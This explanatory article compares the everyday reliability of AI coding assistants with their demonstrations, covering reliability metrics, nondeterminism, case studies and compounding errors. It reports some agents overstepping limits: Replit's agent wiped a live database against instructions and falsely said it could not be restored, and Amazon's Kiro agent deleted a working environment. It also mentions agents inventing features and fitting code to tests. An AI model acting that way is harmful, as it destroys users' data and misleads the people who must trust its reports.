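# How reliable AI coding assistants are in everyday work, compared with demonstrations

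## What reliability means for a coding assistant

An AI coding assistant is a language model, together with the software around it, that writes or changes program code on request. Early assistants completed the line a programmer was typing. Current ones take a task in plain English, such as "fix the failing tests", and can work through many steps alone; developers call an assistant that works this way an agent. A good demonstration shows that an assistant did something hard at least once, but a developer doing everyday work needs it to get ordinary changes right consistently.

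### From a request to a reviewed change

A codebase is the collection of files that make up a program, often thousands of them. The model can only take in and produce text, so separate software, called the harness, gives it tools, files and instructions and runs its commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a final message. Each action is a step, and the complete attempt is a run.

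Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, lists the likely steps for fixing failing tests. (Tests are small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the right answer.) The assistant runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the files involved, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. Everything it reads goes into its context, which is all the text available to the model while it works. When the context reaches its maximum size, the harness replaces it with a summary, and detailed instructions from early in the conversation can get lost. Anthropic therefore advises developers to put permanent rules in a context file, which the harness loads in every session.

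On most teams the edited files do not go straight into the product. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works in a temporary environment, where it changes a separate version of the code, called a branch, and runs the tests. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the shared codebase. In the workflow GitHub describes for beginners, the agent tags a reviewer when it finishes, the reviewer leaves comments, and the agent revises the change. A maintainer is someone responsible for the codebase who decides whether to merge the change.

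A coding assistant's loop is not guaranteed to stop when the work is right. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that in ordinary interactive use, the loop stops when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context. Tests catch only the mistakes somebody wrote a test for. So a run can end with a message reporting success when the work is wrong or half-finished, which is a silent failure that the reviewer has to find.

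### Why the same request gives different results

Some of the variation is deliberate. As Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs should be identical.

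Even with random sampling turned off, a coding assistant can give different answers to the same prompt. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies changing batch sizes as the largest source of the remaining variation. Computers round as they add, and a different batch size can group the same sum differently, which changes the last digits. Occasionally this changes which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks.

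A single different token can change the rest of a run, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check solutions to 500 real issues from software projects. With one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs diverged at the fifth token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero.

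The researchers also traced one pair of temperature-zero runs in detail. The task was to change the code that splits long lists into pages in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. One pair cannot prove that the phrasing caused the failure, but it shows that identical requests can end in opposite results. Lowering the temperature to reduce randomness can also lower the success rate. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

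The longer a task is, the more points there are at which repeated runs can diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in business web applications, reports three runs of the same task for two models. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on the first run and 0.10 on the third, while Gemini scored 0.10 on the first two and 0.70 on the third. Someone who saw only one run could have picked either model, depending on which run it was.

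The conditions an assistant works under also change. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least machine resources. The codebase changes as colleagues merge their work. The assistant is updated too, so the same prompt may reach a rather different system six months later. Codex has separate built-in instructions for particular models, as Bolin notes, so switching models can also change the instructions. One update to Claude Code changed, for some users, whether the assistant starts out asking permission before it acts.

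### Measuring peak capability and reliability

Peak capability is the hardest thing an assistant can do at least once in several attempts. Reliability is how dependably it succeeds on the tasks people give it, and how it behaves when it fails. Three measures make the success part exact. For a given task:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds;
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds;
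- pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed.

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Unless p is 0 or 1, pass@k rises and pass^k falls as k increases.

pass@k suits problems where a machine can recognise the right answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested an early OpenAI model on 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% with one attempt each, and 77.5% with 100 attempts when the tests picked the winner. As Chen and colleagues point out, that second figure presumes an oracle that already knows the tests. When they picked one of the 100 answers without the tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%. Most of the gain from extra attempts was out of reach without a way to recognise a correct answer.

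*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where every customer needs the right outcome. It measures the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all k tries. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the paper's retail tasks in a single try, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

Nobody observes p directly. What an experimenter has is n runs of a task, of which c succeeded, and the unbiased estimates from those are:

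pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c, k) is zero when c is smaller than k. The first formula is one minus the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run failed. The second is the share of groups in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%, and pass@5 is 100%, because with only two failures, every group of five includes a success.

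pass^k is often approximated as (c/n)^k, which Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, presents as the formula itself. In the example above, the approximation gives 33% instead of 22%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that it is too high on average because it can count the same run more than once. For example, if a task with p = 0.5 is run twice, the true pass^2 is 25%. For zero, one and two successes, the approximation gives 0%, 25% and 100%, while the unbiased formula gives 0%, 0% and 100%. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the approximation averages 37.5% and the unbiased formula averages 25%.

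*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks with 20 runs per task, uses the shortcut because the unbiased estimate drops to zero whenever c is below k. Accepting some bias to avoid this seems reasonable if readers know about it.

A worse mistake is to average the success rates across tasks and then raise that average to a power. Milletarì and Kundu compute each task's figure separately and then take the mean. GPT-4o's average of 61% raised to the eighth power is about 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured a pass^8 of 25%. The measured figure is higher because the model solved some tasks nearly every time.

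Both estimates also assume that the runs are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that earlier attempts must leave nothing changed for later ones. This condition often fails in daily work, where a second attempt may start from the files the first one left behind. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds that runs can succeed or fail together because they share hidden conditions, such as a prompt template.

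### Two assistants with the same average

Suppose assistant A always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while assistant B has a 60% chance of solving each task. Both would score about 60% on a benchmark that runs each task once, but five runs per task would show the difference. The last row of the table is a real case, the coding model Devstral-2 in one of the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

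| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Assistant B | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Devstral-2, measured | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Once a team has learned which kinds of task assistant A handles, it gives A those and does the rest itself. The team can't divide the work this way with assistant B, because any piece of B's work may be wrong. Somebody has to check all of it and redo two jobs in five.

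Assistant A is easier to work with than B only if the team can tell in advance which tasks A will solve. On five different tasks picked at random, either assistant has about an 8% chance of getting all five right. Where the team has a quick, trustworthy way to check answers, B is the better choice. If the team runs B five times on each task and keeps an answer that passes the check, B solves nearly every task, while A still solves 60%.

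Devstral-2 falls between A and B, somewhat closer to A. An assistant that behaved exactly like B and had the same average would have scored about 99% on pass@5 and 10% on pass^5. The gap between Devstral-2's measured pass@5 and pass^5 means that, in five runs, it would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on about 27% of the tasks. On the rest, it would either succeed every time or fail every time, so a team could in principle learn which result to expect.

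### Four sides of reliability

Pass rates measure how often an assistant succeeds, but not what its failures are like. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a fuller, four-part definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

Consistency means behaving the same way under identical conditions. An assistant is inconsistent if it adds a date field to a form correctly on four runs and edits the wrong form on the fifth. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the observed success rate on a task. An assistant that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds on 60% of runs of every task scores 0.04. An assistant that always fails every task also scores 1, because the measure deliberately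 excludes capability. No developer would call that assistant reliable, so the score should be reported with a pass rate.

Robustness means continuing to work well when conditions change slightly. "Remove the unused login page" and "delete the login page nobody uses any more" should lead to equally good work, and if a server times out while the tests run, the assistant should try again instead of abandoning the task. The measure is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the rate under normal conditions, capped at 1.

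Predictability is whether people can tell in advance which work to trust. When an assistant reports 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time, and it should be more confident in work it gets right than in work it gets wrong. A coding assistant might, for example, finish a task by warning that the refund code has no tests and needs a person to look at it. Warnings like this would let a team find the 40% of tasks that A fails before the failures cause problems.

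Bounded harm, which the paper calls safety in a narrow sense, is about how bad a failure can get. A pass rate counts a report that lists customers in the wrong order and a stray command that deletes the customer table as one failure each, though the deletion is far worse. The harness can limit the damage. Claude Code, for example, saves a copy of each file before editing it so that a user can undo a bad edit, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't work for actions on remote databases or deployments. Rabanser and colleagues leave bounded harm out of their overall score so that 99 harmless runs don't hide one catastrophe in the average.

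All of these measurements eventually go out of date. In *New Paper*, a post for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan advise testing again as models and environments change.

Different kinds of evidence about coding assistants are useful for different questions. A single case, such as an impressive demonstration or a deleted database, shows that something can happen but gives little indication of how often. Theory can predict how a given error rate would affect a long task, if its assumptions hold. Repeated runs measure how often an assistant succeeds at the same task, usually one that comes with automatic tests. Maintainers can then review the code that passes to judge whether it is good enough to merge. Experiments on context isolate the effect of giving an assistant a codebase's conventions. Establishing whether developers save time requires a randomized trial, in which chance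 decides who uses the assistant or on which tasks. Records of working teams cover ordinary use over months, but a team that adopts an assistant usually changes other things too, which makes the assistant's effect hard to isolate.

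## What single demonstrations and accidents show

Single demonstrations and accidents can't show how often AI coding assistants succeed or fail, because that requires knowing the number of attempts, and people who publish a striking result rarely publish the unremarkable ones.

### How little one result reveals about a rate

If an assistant succeeds at a task 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A company that makes 20 attempts and shows the best one will usually have a video of a success, and viewers can't tell it apart from a video of an assistant that succeeds every time.

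A single attempt with no hidden retries is hardly more informative. If an assistant succeeds on its only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 2.5% to 100%. The interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so it excludes only the rates below 2.5%, at which a success would have been less likely than that.

An AI coding assistant can succeed many times in a row and still have a high failure rate. One that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 20 runs in a row right (0.86^20). Twenty straight successes therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 14% with 95% confidence, or about 17% with 97.5% confidence. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure.

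Retries are only one way to make an assistant look better in a demonstration than in everyday use. The maker also chooses the task, and tends to choose one with a detailed specification and an automatic check. People may do a lot of work that the audience never sees, such as rewriting the instructions between attempts or building tests to guide the assistant. The demonstration normally ends when the program first works, whereas developers have to keep most software working for years while they change it. None of this has to be dishonest. A hard, well-specified task makes sense for finding an assistant's limits, but it isn't typical of a developer's everyday work.

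### Devin, 2024 and 2025

In March 2024 the startup Cognition announced a coding agent called Devin. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, presented it as a "tireless, skilled teammate" and showed videos of it building a website, fixing bugs and doing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. Wu also reported that Devin, tested on a random quarter of the issues in the benchmark SWE-bench, resolved 13.86% without help. This was a big advance on the best earlier result of 1.96%, but Devin still failed on about six issues in seven.

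The developer Carl Brown examined the Upwork video and argued that Devin had not done what the client asked for. According to ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*, Brown did the job himself in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on it and failed.

A team at the AI company Answer.AI then tried Devin on the team's own work for a month and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). The first job was to copy data from a Notion database into Google Sheets. Devin read the documentation, guided the user through setting up the accounts and finished in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human attention. A second early job, a small program that tracks planets, also went well. Over the month, though, the team counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results in 20 tasks.

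Some of the failures wasted a lot of time. Devin spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service didn't support, and made up features that the service didn't have. One team member worked through Devin's attempts at a database feature for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes. At least one failure wasn't obvious at first. Devin delivered a visual theme that looked fine, but the colours on the screen came from the default theme and Devin's theme did nothing.

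The team also couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed, so it couldn't choose in advance which ones to hand over. Even tasks that resembled the early successes failed.

Twenty tasks is a small sample. If they were drawn at random from the team's work, the 95% interval for Devin's success rate would be about 3% to 38%. A smaller trial had a similar result. In *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI spent $212 on 10 tasks and got one complete success, on the simplest task. Cognition's own benchmark figure of 13.86% was also close, since at that rate Devin would complete about three tasks in 20. The benchmark tasks were quite different, so the match is partly luck, but anyone who had relied on that figure rather than the videos would have been less disappointed.

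### A browser built in a week

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, announced in January 2026 that a large group of agents had built a web browser from scratch. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", and his post got more than 6 million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

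Two days after the announcement, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser from its published source code, but the build failed with 34 errors. The developer also checked the latest 100 saved versions and didn't find one that compiled cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). Cursor had not published build instructions or marked any version as working.

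Cursor soon added build instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reports that he followed them and got a working browser window. It displayed his own website and Google's home page legibly and mostly correctly. One of Google's buttons had a huge plus sign floating near it, and the name on the browser's tab was garbled.

These two results are compatible. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains that Cursor deliberately let the agents save code with small errors. When the system required every change to be correct, one typo could stop all the agents, because many would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Lin reports that without the rule, errors stayed at a small, steady rate and other agents soon fixed them. At its peak, the system saved about 1,000 changes an hour. At that speed, 100 versions cover only six minutes, so the failed builds prove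 only that someone who downloaded the browser at that moment got a program that would not build. It may have worked at other times. Lin suggests that such a system needs a final clean-up pass before each release.

In an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, the engineer behind the project said the team had built the browser to study how agents behave in large numbers and never meant it to be usable. The agents had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, while they were still writing the code to run it. They had also used existing libraries for some of the page layout, although the instructions called for a browser written from scratch.

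The claim that no human helped is true of the week-long run, which nobody could steer once it had started, but not of the project as a whole. Lin describes several earlier designs that failed, including one in which 20 agents did only as much work as one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting for each other. The first simple browser had an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser. Lin's team rewrote the instructions as they learned, and in a later run they listed libraries that the agents must not use.

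The experiment showed that thousands of agents could produce a very large program that displays real web pages mostly correctly, but it didn't show that the task needed that many. Within two weeks of the announcement, the same critic, annoyed by the hype, had made a browser with a single agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reported that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, and used no outside Rust libraries. A person directed the agent throughout, so comparing the two projects isn't entirely fair, but the smaller one is perhaps closer to how a developer would really use an assistant.

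### A C compiler, and what happened when outsiders ran it

In February 2026 Anthropic published a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 AI agents wrote it in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code, passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, and could build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor.

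Carlini lists many limitations. The compiler relied on GCC, the standard free compiler, for one stage of starting up Linux on ordinary PCs. The demonstration video also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. The compiled programs ran slowly, and the compiler was "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler". Towards the end, new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He tried hard to remove several of these limitations but did not fully succeed. He says he designed the project to find out what models could "just barely achieve", so it measured peak capability.

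The agents wrote all the code, but Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and other feedback he gave them. For example, when all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he wrote a program that compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the result broke, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, so different agents could look for different bugs. Someone who wants a similar result has to supply similar help, and most software has no finished, trusted equivalent to compare with.

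*CCC vs GCC* (2026) tested the compiler independently. The compiler processed all 2,844 C files in a standard configuration of Linux 6.9 without an error, but the next stage, which joins the compiled files into one program, failed with about 40,000 errors. The author traced these to incorrect tables in the compiler's output. A competent outsider could therefore follow the headline claim and end up without a working Linux, although one failed build on one setup doesn't show that Anthropic's own build never worked.

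The same test used the compiler on SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite answered every query correctly, but took 2 hours and 6 minutes to run a benchmark that took 10 seconds when GCC had compiled it with optimisation off. That is 737 times slower, but a single query accounts for about 98% of the time. Without that query, SQLite was roughly 12 times slower. Some simple operations were hardly slower at all, so a user who tried only those would have thought the compiler nearly finished.

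The example in the project's own instructions, a program that prints "Hello world" and that beginners write on their first day, failed on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux because the compiler looked for some standard files in the wrong place. Coding assistants that can do a hard task quite often fail at the easier tasks beneath it, although people tend to assume that being able to do the hard task means being able to do the easier ones.

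Two compiler specialists read the compiler's code or tested its behaviour. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that the compiler handled rare and intricate features of C but accepted many programs that a compiler must reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole records. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, called the project a real milestone and compared its quality to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Lattner, who built the Clang compiler, saw signs that the agents had fitted the design to the tests, and expected the compiler to do badly on other code.

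A later project did measure a success rate. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes another C compiler that agents built from an almost empty folder. The researchers generated 100 random C programs and compared the results with Clang's. At first 61 matched. Another 29 failed to compile because of one type of fault, and 6 compiled without an error but gave wrong results, which is the worst outcome because nothing warns the user. After repairs, 93 of the 100 passed, including all of the original 61. The repairs targeted failures in this same set, so 93% is probably too high for new programs. Even so, a pass rate on a known set of tests is far more useful than a working example.

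### Rewriting curl

By the autumn of 2026, projects of this size no longer required the backing of an AI company. curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, written in C. People had long asked its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, when he would rewrite it in Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors. Two AI-made Rust versions appeared that autumn. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that they exist and finds it fascinating that agents could do the work in a few weeks. The maker of one said it cost $8,600.

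Stenberg also thinks that curl was an unusually easy target. Models have trained on its code for years, its documentation is very good, and its thousands of test cases let the agents convert the code and then polish it until the tests passed. His main objection is that writing the code once was never the difficult part. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he says that while agents spent about three weeks turning curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, the project merged over 300 changes to the original. The rewrites have none of these changes, which include about 200 bug fixes and repairs to a few security holes, and he asks whether they will keep up. Stenberg has an obvious interest in the original, and agents might well be able to port the fixes too. But nobody has shown that yet, and doing so would require a demonstration that continues past the first working version.

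Passing the tests is also limited evidence that a translation is correct. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) took eleven research systems that translate C into Rust and tested their output against the original programs. All eleven had released defective translations, 86 of which the systems' own checks had accepted. In one system, a formal verification tool had recorded 90 passes, but none had reached the statement it was supposed to verify. The study didn't cover the curl rewrites, which may be better, but its results are a good reason to ask how a translation was checked before believing a success rate.

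### Accidents

Accidents are selected in the opposite way from demonstrations, because runs that do no damage don't make the news. If developers start a million runs in a day and one in 100,000 destroys something, there will be about ten accidents that day, and a reader who sees all ten may conclude that the tool is hopeless. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about accidents, so the published ones don't give a minimum rate either. An accident can still show which permissions made it possible and what would have limited the damage.

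The best-known case happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of the company Replit and posting publicly about it as he worked. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes, it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

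Lemkin's instruction to change nothing was only text in the agent's context. The agent still had permission to alter the live database, so nothing blocked the command when the model generated it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating each application's test database from its live one, and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. If the databases had been separate from the start, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data.

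In a second case, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of Amazon's cloud services the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate a working environment. Amazon disputed this and blamed human error. It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, that any developer tool or manual command could have caused the same problem, and that the interruption affected only a cost-tracking tool in one region. After the interruption, Amazon began requiring a second person's review for access to live systems.

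The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Overly broad permissions are a human mistake, and they also let an agent's bad choice cause an outage. Amazon fairly points out that a person could have typed the same command, but that doesn't show whether a person would have. Finding out would require comparing how often engineers and agents with the same access run commands like this, and neither side offered that comparison.

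The same type of failure did much less damage in Carlini's compiler project. He used a setting that let the agents run any command without asking permission. One agent force-quit every copy of the program that runs other commands, which shut down the agent itself. Each agent worked inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files, so the only loss was that agent's loop. He advises anyone who copies his setup to use a container.

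These cases support giving an agent only the access its task requires and keeping backups it can't reach, though they don't show how often agents do damage. Those precautions make sense at almost any failure rate, since losing one database can outweigh the benefit of many successful runs.

### When an assistant gets worse by itself

A demonstration's results can also become outdated because the assistant changes, even when its users change nothing. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's models had become worse. The company's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

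One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server, and later requests from the same user were likely to go there too. Some developers therefore had a bad assistant for days while their colleagues noticed nothing, and both groups had good reason for their opinions of it.

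Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake and still passes. Even if a developer had tested the assistant thoroughly in July and found it good, that result could have been out of date by the end of August.

This can also happen outside the model's servers. In April 2026 Anthropic published another post-mortem, in which it attributed a new round of complaints to changes in the Claude Code harness. Among other things, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce waiting times, and a bug had discarded the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. A team that relies on an assistant can check for such problems by rerunning a few of its own tasks from time to time, particularly after an update.

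### Do demonstrations predict what comes next?

There is a good case for taking demonstrations more seriously than this section has. Assistants often do routinely what they could barely do a year or two earlier, and people who dismissed the early examples have tended to be wrong about how the technology would develop.

Devin is the clearest example. Its 13.86% on SWE-bench was the record in 2024, and *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* reports that agents with the latest models routinely passed 80% in 2025. The comparison is a bit loose because developers now mostly report scores on SWE-Bench-Verified, a cleaned-up subset, but no choice of subset could explain a gap that large. Devin also improved in use. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) states that customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier.

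Carlini gave the compiler task to successive Claude models. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Cursor offered the system behind its browser to paying customers about a month after that experiment, as described in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a product at OpenAI that people use every day and in which agents wrote every line, with humans steering, so at least one such program has survived beyond its first working version. The growing length of task that agents can complete is further evidence of progress.

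Even curl's maintainer has seen a change of this kind. In October 2026, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the AI-assisted security reports he now receives are "typically accurate and correct", though much too wordy. He no longer thinks they deserve to be called slop.

Demonstrations are decent evidence of which tasks assistants will soon handle, especially when the maker reports how earlier models did on the same task, as Carlini does. They are weaker evidence of when assistants will handle those tasks, or how reliably. Some of their apparent predictive success comes from hindsight, since people remember the demonstrations that proved predictive and nobody seems to have kept a list of the ones that led nowhere.

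By Cognition's account, the improvement has also been uneven. The company says Devin is strong on tasks that have clear requirements and checkable results and would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It admits that Devin still can't take an ambiguous project from start to finish, and that it usually does worse when the user adds requirements halfway through. The merge rate doubled in a year, but customers still left one in three of Devin's pull requests unmerged. That figure comes from the seller and depends on which tasks customers choose to hand over, so another team's rate could be much higher or lower.

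## How failures compound over many steps

A coding assistant that rarely gets any one step wrong can still fail most long tasks, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. The simple arithmetic behind this relies on assumptions that are only partly true of real programming.

### The basic model

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the chance of completing the task is p^n. This has the same form as pass^k, but it multiplies the probabilities of steps within one run instead of those of whole runs.

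| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

By the same calculation, a 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time only if each step succeeds with probability 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9%. That allows roughly one error in 950 steps.

If an assistant gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish at a success rate s is ln(s) / ln(p) steps. At 99% per step, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance at 693 steps, ten times as many, although the gain in accuracy would hardly show on a chart. For this reason, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

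### Catching mistakes along the way

In the basic model, every mistake is final, but a coding assistant gets a lot of feedback while it works. The compiler rejects a misspelled function name, or a test that passed earlier now fails. If checks catch a share c of the errors and the assistant repairs them, the error rate per step falls from e to e × (1 − c). With a 1% error rate and checks that catch 90% of errors, the rate falls to 0.1%, and a 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%.

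If the assistant repairs only half of the errors that the checks catch, the 100-step task succeeds 58% of the time. Checks catch some kinds of error much better than others. A compiler detects when a function receives text instead of a number, but not when the code charges a customer twice. Adding more checks of the same kind therefore helps less and less, and the errors left at the end of a long run are mostly ones that none of the checks were designed to detect.

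The timing of checks also matters. If the assistant gets a database column name wrong and a check catches the error immediately, the assistant changes one line. If the check runs 50 steps later, the assistant may have to change every file it has written since the error.

### Steps that matter more than others

Many steps in a coding run can go wrong without doing any harm. An assistant that opens the wrong file usually just opens another one. If only 10 steps in a 100-step run can ruin the task, and the assistant gets each of those right 99% of the time, the whole task will succeed about 90% of the time.

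A single hard decision can cause most of a task's failures. Suppose 99 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time, and one, such as choosing how to store customers' addresses, succeeds half the time. The whole task succeeds about 45% of the time. Making the 99 easy steps perfect would raise that only to 50%, while a developer who made the one hard decision correctly would raise it to about 91%. The average error rate per step wouldn't help the developer much, because it doesn't show which step is likely to fail.

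### When one error leads to another

Errors are also correlated, which can raise or lower the completion rate. Suppose an assistant interprets the codebase correctly in half of its runs and makes no errors in them, but gets 2% of steps wrong in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if errors were independent, because more of the errors occur in runs that have already failed.

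Sinha and colleagues studied a more harmful kind of link between errors, in which a model's own mistakes cause further ones. They gave each model a list that assigned numbers to common five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, reached turn 15 without an error less than half the time.

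The researchers then edited the record of the models' earlier answers. The more wrong answers they put into it, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models stayed almost perfect when the record was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A likely reason is that models learn in training to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of errors most probably continues with another error.

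Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Coding assistants now generally use models that reason, so the effect may be much weaker in current products. But the experiment involved only adding numbers. A coding assistant also leaves its mistakes in the codebase, so later steps can still rely on a faulty function after a new conversation has cleared the context.

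Self-conditioning matters only if a task can still succeed after the first mistake. In the basic model, the first error makes the whole task fail, so later errors make no difference. Coding assistants often do recover from mistakes, so an effect that makes recovery less likely could significantly lower their success rate.

A longer task can make the individual steps harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of small calculations in which each result fed into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, and in 72% when the same 24 steps began a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps.

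When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. This somewhat supports dividing a long coding job into separate runs. However, Zhao supplied the correct starting value for the second half, so a developer who wants the same benefit has to make sure the first half of the code is right.

### LeCun's argument that errors must grow

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. LeCun argued that every token has some chance e of making the answer wrong, and that the model can't correct the error afterward. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

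The algebra is right, but its premises are doubtful. At an error rate of one token in 1,000, a model would get a 10,000-token program right about once in 22,000 attempts. Assistants now routinely write correct programs of that length. One reason is that most tokens don't affect whether a program works. For example, it will run the same whether a variable is called "items" or "products". Fatal errors must therefore be far rarer than one in 1,000 tokens, or limited to a few important choices.

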